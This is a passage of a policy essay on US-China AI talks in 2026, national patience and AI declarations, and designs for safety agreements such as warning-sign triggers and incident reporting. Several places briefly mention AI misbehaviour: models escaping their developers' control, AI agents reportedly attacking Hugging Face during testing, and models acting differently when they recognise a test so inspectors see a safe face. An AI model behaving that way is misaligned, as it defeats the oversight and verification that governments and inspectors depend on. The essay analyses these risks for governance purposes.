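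The incident channel is also vaguer than the common comparison with the Cold War hotline suggests. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. According to Yang, the channel so far amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. Neither is an AI specialist, so a warning about a model that had escaped its developer's control might take time to reach people who could act on it.

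The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Still, Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. The American side was therefore open to discussing long-run AI risk, though the White House's AI Action Plan does not mention loss of control.

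### What came of the November meeting

Chinese participants wanted the November talks to deal with details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and the consequences for a side that failed to report one. It also proposed bringing more countries into the discussion.

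On 10 November, Bessent set a similar but looser aim. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models, and he expected the two sides to have a direct channel for serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi again asked for coordination on security risks and for human control of AI, and that Trump named "super intelligence", energy and farm products as areas for more cooperation. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI.

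Bessent announced the most concrete result the following day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). This covers more than the 2024 principle, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is less precise. A commander who approves an AI system's list of targets is "involved" even if she spends only a few seconds on each one. The Chinese account does not mention the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

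It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself took place. Neither the Chinese account nor the Reuters report mentions a separate session or an exchange of testing methods. Five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately, but the public results are a statement about military AI and an incident channel whose rules nobody has published.

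Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new American limits on AI chips and changes in American politics could test the improved relations. Democrats will take control of Congress in January.

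### Does signing follow patience?

All seven countries in the next table signed the Bletchley Declaration, so signing it does not distinguish patient countries from impatient ones. The countries differ in which of the other three documents they signed. Germany counts as a signatory of the treaty because the European Union signed it.

| Country | Patience | Seoul ministers' statement | Paris statement | Council of Europe treaty |
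|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.81 | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Germany | 0.62 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | 0.54 | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | 0.40 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Japan | 0.11 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| India | −0.11 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Brazil | −0.26 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

When each signatory is paired with each non-signatory, the signatory is more patient in 8 of 10 pairs for Seoul, 1 of 10 for Paris and 11 of 12 for the treaty. Taken alone, the results for Seoul and the treaty would suggest that patient countries cooperate more, while those for Paris would suggest the opposite.

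A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that patient countries had less reason to sign in Paris because the Paris statement hardly dealt with severe risks, whereas the Seoul statement did. The British objection fits this reply, but the American one does not, because Vance complained of too much regulation rather than too little attention to danger. Sweden and the Netherlands, the two most patient countries in the Global Preferences Survey, signed in Paris anyway.

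A simpler explanation for the result is that the Council of Europe negotiated the treaty with its own members and a few other countries, including the United States and Japan, but not with China, India or Brazil. China would also have had difficulty accepting a treaty on democracy and the rule of law, regardless of how patient its people are.

The pattern differs again for Hofstede's long-term orientation, on which the signatory scores higher than the non-signatory in 5 of 10 pairs for Seoul and in 8 of 10 for Paris, with one tie. With seven countries and three documents, almost any theory of national culture can fit at least one document.

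The change in American policy is more informative because it occurred within one population whose patience stayed almost constant. The United States signed in Seoul in May 2024 but refused to sign in Paris nine months later, after Trump had replaced Biden. It then signed in New Delhi, still under Trump, once the text contained no commitments he opposed.

The September summit is a direct test of the two culture measures, patience and long-term orientation, for the leading AI powers. Americans are more patient than the Chinese in the Global Preferences Survey, so by that measure the United States should have asked for safeguards. Instead, Xi asked for them, which fits China's higher long-term orientation. But two years earlier, Biden's government had promoted international safety statements that China did not always sign. A cultural explanation would have to account for this reversal.

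### Advantage, distrust and access

Competition explains the American position more easily. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A country in the lead also has more to lose from a shared limit on AI.

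Competition is not a complete explanation either, because Biden and Trump chose different policies while the United States was ahead. Biden's government supported international safety statements, including the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, while restricting chip sales to China, so it could promote caution without giving up its lead. Trump has kept the chip restrictions but sees little value in international rules.

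The race has also become closer. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence puts the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Over the same months, the two governments moved from talks that produced nothing to an incident channel. This fits the argument that a truce makes more sense when a race is close. The governments could equally have been responding to frightening events that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face.

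The leading AI countries also appear to be protecting their freedom of action on military AI. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of AI in war, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma because governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

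Distrust continued during the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. His remark gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that an American proposal for safety limits is meant to keep China behind.

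Analysts disagree about whether better verification could overcome this distrust. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said no when asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage. He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the necessary data, and that shared standards and guidelines are more realistic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. He thinks engineers could exchange methods for testing whether a model might escape control, even if neither country accepts binding limits.

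Wagman is more hopeful because she sets a lower standard for verification. Inspectors would only have to catch enough violations, with high enough penalties, to make compliance the better choice. She and Lewis disagree about whether anyone can observe dangerous AI development well enough. Missile silos could be counted from satellite images, but two data centres that look alike from above may be used for very different work.

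The obstacle is different for most poorer countries, which are unlikely to build the most advanced models soon and may see a limit on those models as a way to preserve other countries' lead. Their governments have instead asked for computing power, training and a say in the rules. Even a perfectly patient government would want access to a technology that could improve its schools and hospitals for decades, so these requests aren't clear evidence of impatience, though a supporter of the hypothesis might read them that way because people in poorer countries usually score lower on patience.

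None of these explanations requires countries to differ in patience. The demand for access helps explain why priorities changed between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and competition and distrust help explain why the American and Chinese governments have agreed on so little.

### Paying benefits early

Even if patience has played little part so far, negotiators may face governments that value the future differently. They could reach an agreement with an impatient government by paying it early. Suppose that a limit on AI would cost a country 1 unit a year for ever, starting in three years. A patient country with a discount rate of 5 per cent would value that cost at 18.1 units today, while an impatient one with a rate of 20 per cent would value it at only 3.5. An immediate payment of 4 units would therefore persuade the impatient country but not the patient one.

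George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might begin with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips, because quick, visible results could build trust.

The main objection is that the country may take the payment and then leave the agreement. In the example, just before its obligations begin, the impatient country has already been paid and values the remaining cost at 6 units. Spreading payments over the life of the agreement, as the fund that supported the Montreal Protocol did, reduces the temptation to leave, but an impatient country values later payments less.

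The other side must also want the early benefit. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent reported few orders because China is trying to build its own chips. An American offer of more chips might therefore secure less restraint from China than it would have a few years ago.

### Sharing access to AI

A second design would give countries access to advanced AI in return for following safety rules. This could appeal to governments that care mainly about near-term benefits, since they would receive models or computing power now, and to governments worried about long-run AI risk, since more countries would accept the rules. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed such an exchange, called "Chips for Peace", in 2024. Under his proposal, leading states would regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits with countries that did the same, and use their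 control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting the rules.

Sharing AI can spread the danger the agreement is supposed to prevent. O'Keefe's name for the plan recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI providers could reduce this risk by offering models over the internet and keeping the underlying files, so they could withdraw access. Poorer countries might then object to depending on a foreign government.

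Governments in the Global South can also turn to Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and run without further permission. Yang reports that Chinese models handle about two-thirds of the text that developers in the Global South process through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Access to a closed American model would be a weak incentive to accept safety conditions for a government that could already get a nearly equal model without them.

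### Commitments that warning signs trigger

Wagman proposes that governments negotiate "when to brake" instead of how fast AI should advance. They would agree in advance on signs that dangerous capabilities were approaching, and on which development work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. Her examples of these signs include AI doing much more of the research on AI, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual increases in computing power.

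This could help countries that disagree about the danger. Suppose two governments would each lose 100 units by pausing in two years' time, and both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If one sees a 50 per cent chance that the warning signs will appear by then and the other sees a 5 per cent chance, their expected losses today are about 45 and 4.5 units. The sceptical government expects to lose little by promising to pause, because it thinks the warning signs are unlikely to appear.

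The two governments may still disagree when the signs appear. Suppose a sign would occur in 90 per cent of dangerous situations and 10 per cent of safe ones. A government that had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent would raise its estimate to 50 per cent, and one that had started at 2 per cent would raise its estimate to about 16 per cent. The second government might decide to continue, even though it had agreed on the sign and accepted that it had occurred.

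Measuring the signs is harder still. Sheehan notes that some systems may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model could appear safe to inspectors but act unsafely in use. A government could also keep its most capable model away from the tests. Wagman, who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, accepts that verification will be imperfect. The task force is a possible model for enforcement. It has no treaty, but it publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes banks more reluctant to deal with them. This pressure would be much weaker against the United States or China.

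### Reporting incidents

Governments would give up less by reporting incidents than by agreeing to a pause, so agreement on reporting depends less on how they value the future. A country that quickly learns a model has escaped control elsewhere can protect its own networks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, including incidents that are already public, and share more as they gain confidence.

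Governments have reasons to keep the most serious incidents secret, since a report could embarrass them or reveal a weakness. If reporting an incident does a government 2 units of harm and being caught hiding it does 10, the government should report only when the chance of being caught is at least 20 per cent. The September agreement has no published penalty for failing to report, so the Chinese commentary's proposal for deadlines and consequences matters more than the choice of telephone line.

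Abiri also objects that a reporting system begins to work only after something has gone wrong. The delay may be acceptable when people can repair the harm, as with a stolen database, but the first report might come too late if people lose control of a system that can copy itself. Reports of smaller incidents could still help prevent a catastrophe, as they do in aviation, if governments share enough detail for engineers to learn from them.

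### Agreements among a few leading states

An agreement between two or three leading states needs fewer signatures and fewer inspectors than a global one, and it depends on the patience of fewer governments. Abiri argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The two governments could require similar tests under their own laws. Each could then partly check the other's compliance by examining released models, without inspecting secret laboratories.

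Yang doubts that an agreement between two governments can control a technology that spreads so easily. A few states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places under military command, but anyone with suitable computers can copy and change a downloadable model. He thinks that AI risk spreads like a disease, and that the two governments missed a chance to build a real early-warning system. Rules on release would help only if they applied before developers published a model's files, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

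Other countries may also refuse rules they had no part in writing. Their refusal matters less while a few companies in two countries develop most of the largest models, but it matters more as the cost of matching a given level of ability falls. Leading states could start with a small agreement and later offer other countries access to the technology in return for joining. China supports a central role for the United Nations and the United States rejects global governance, which would make even that second step difficult.
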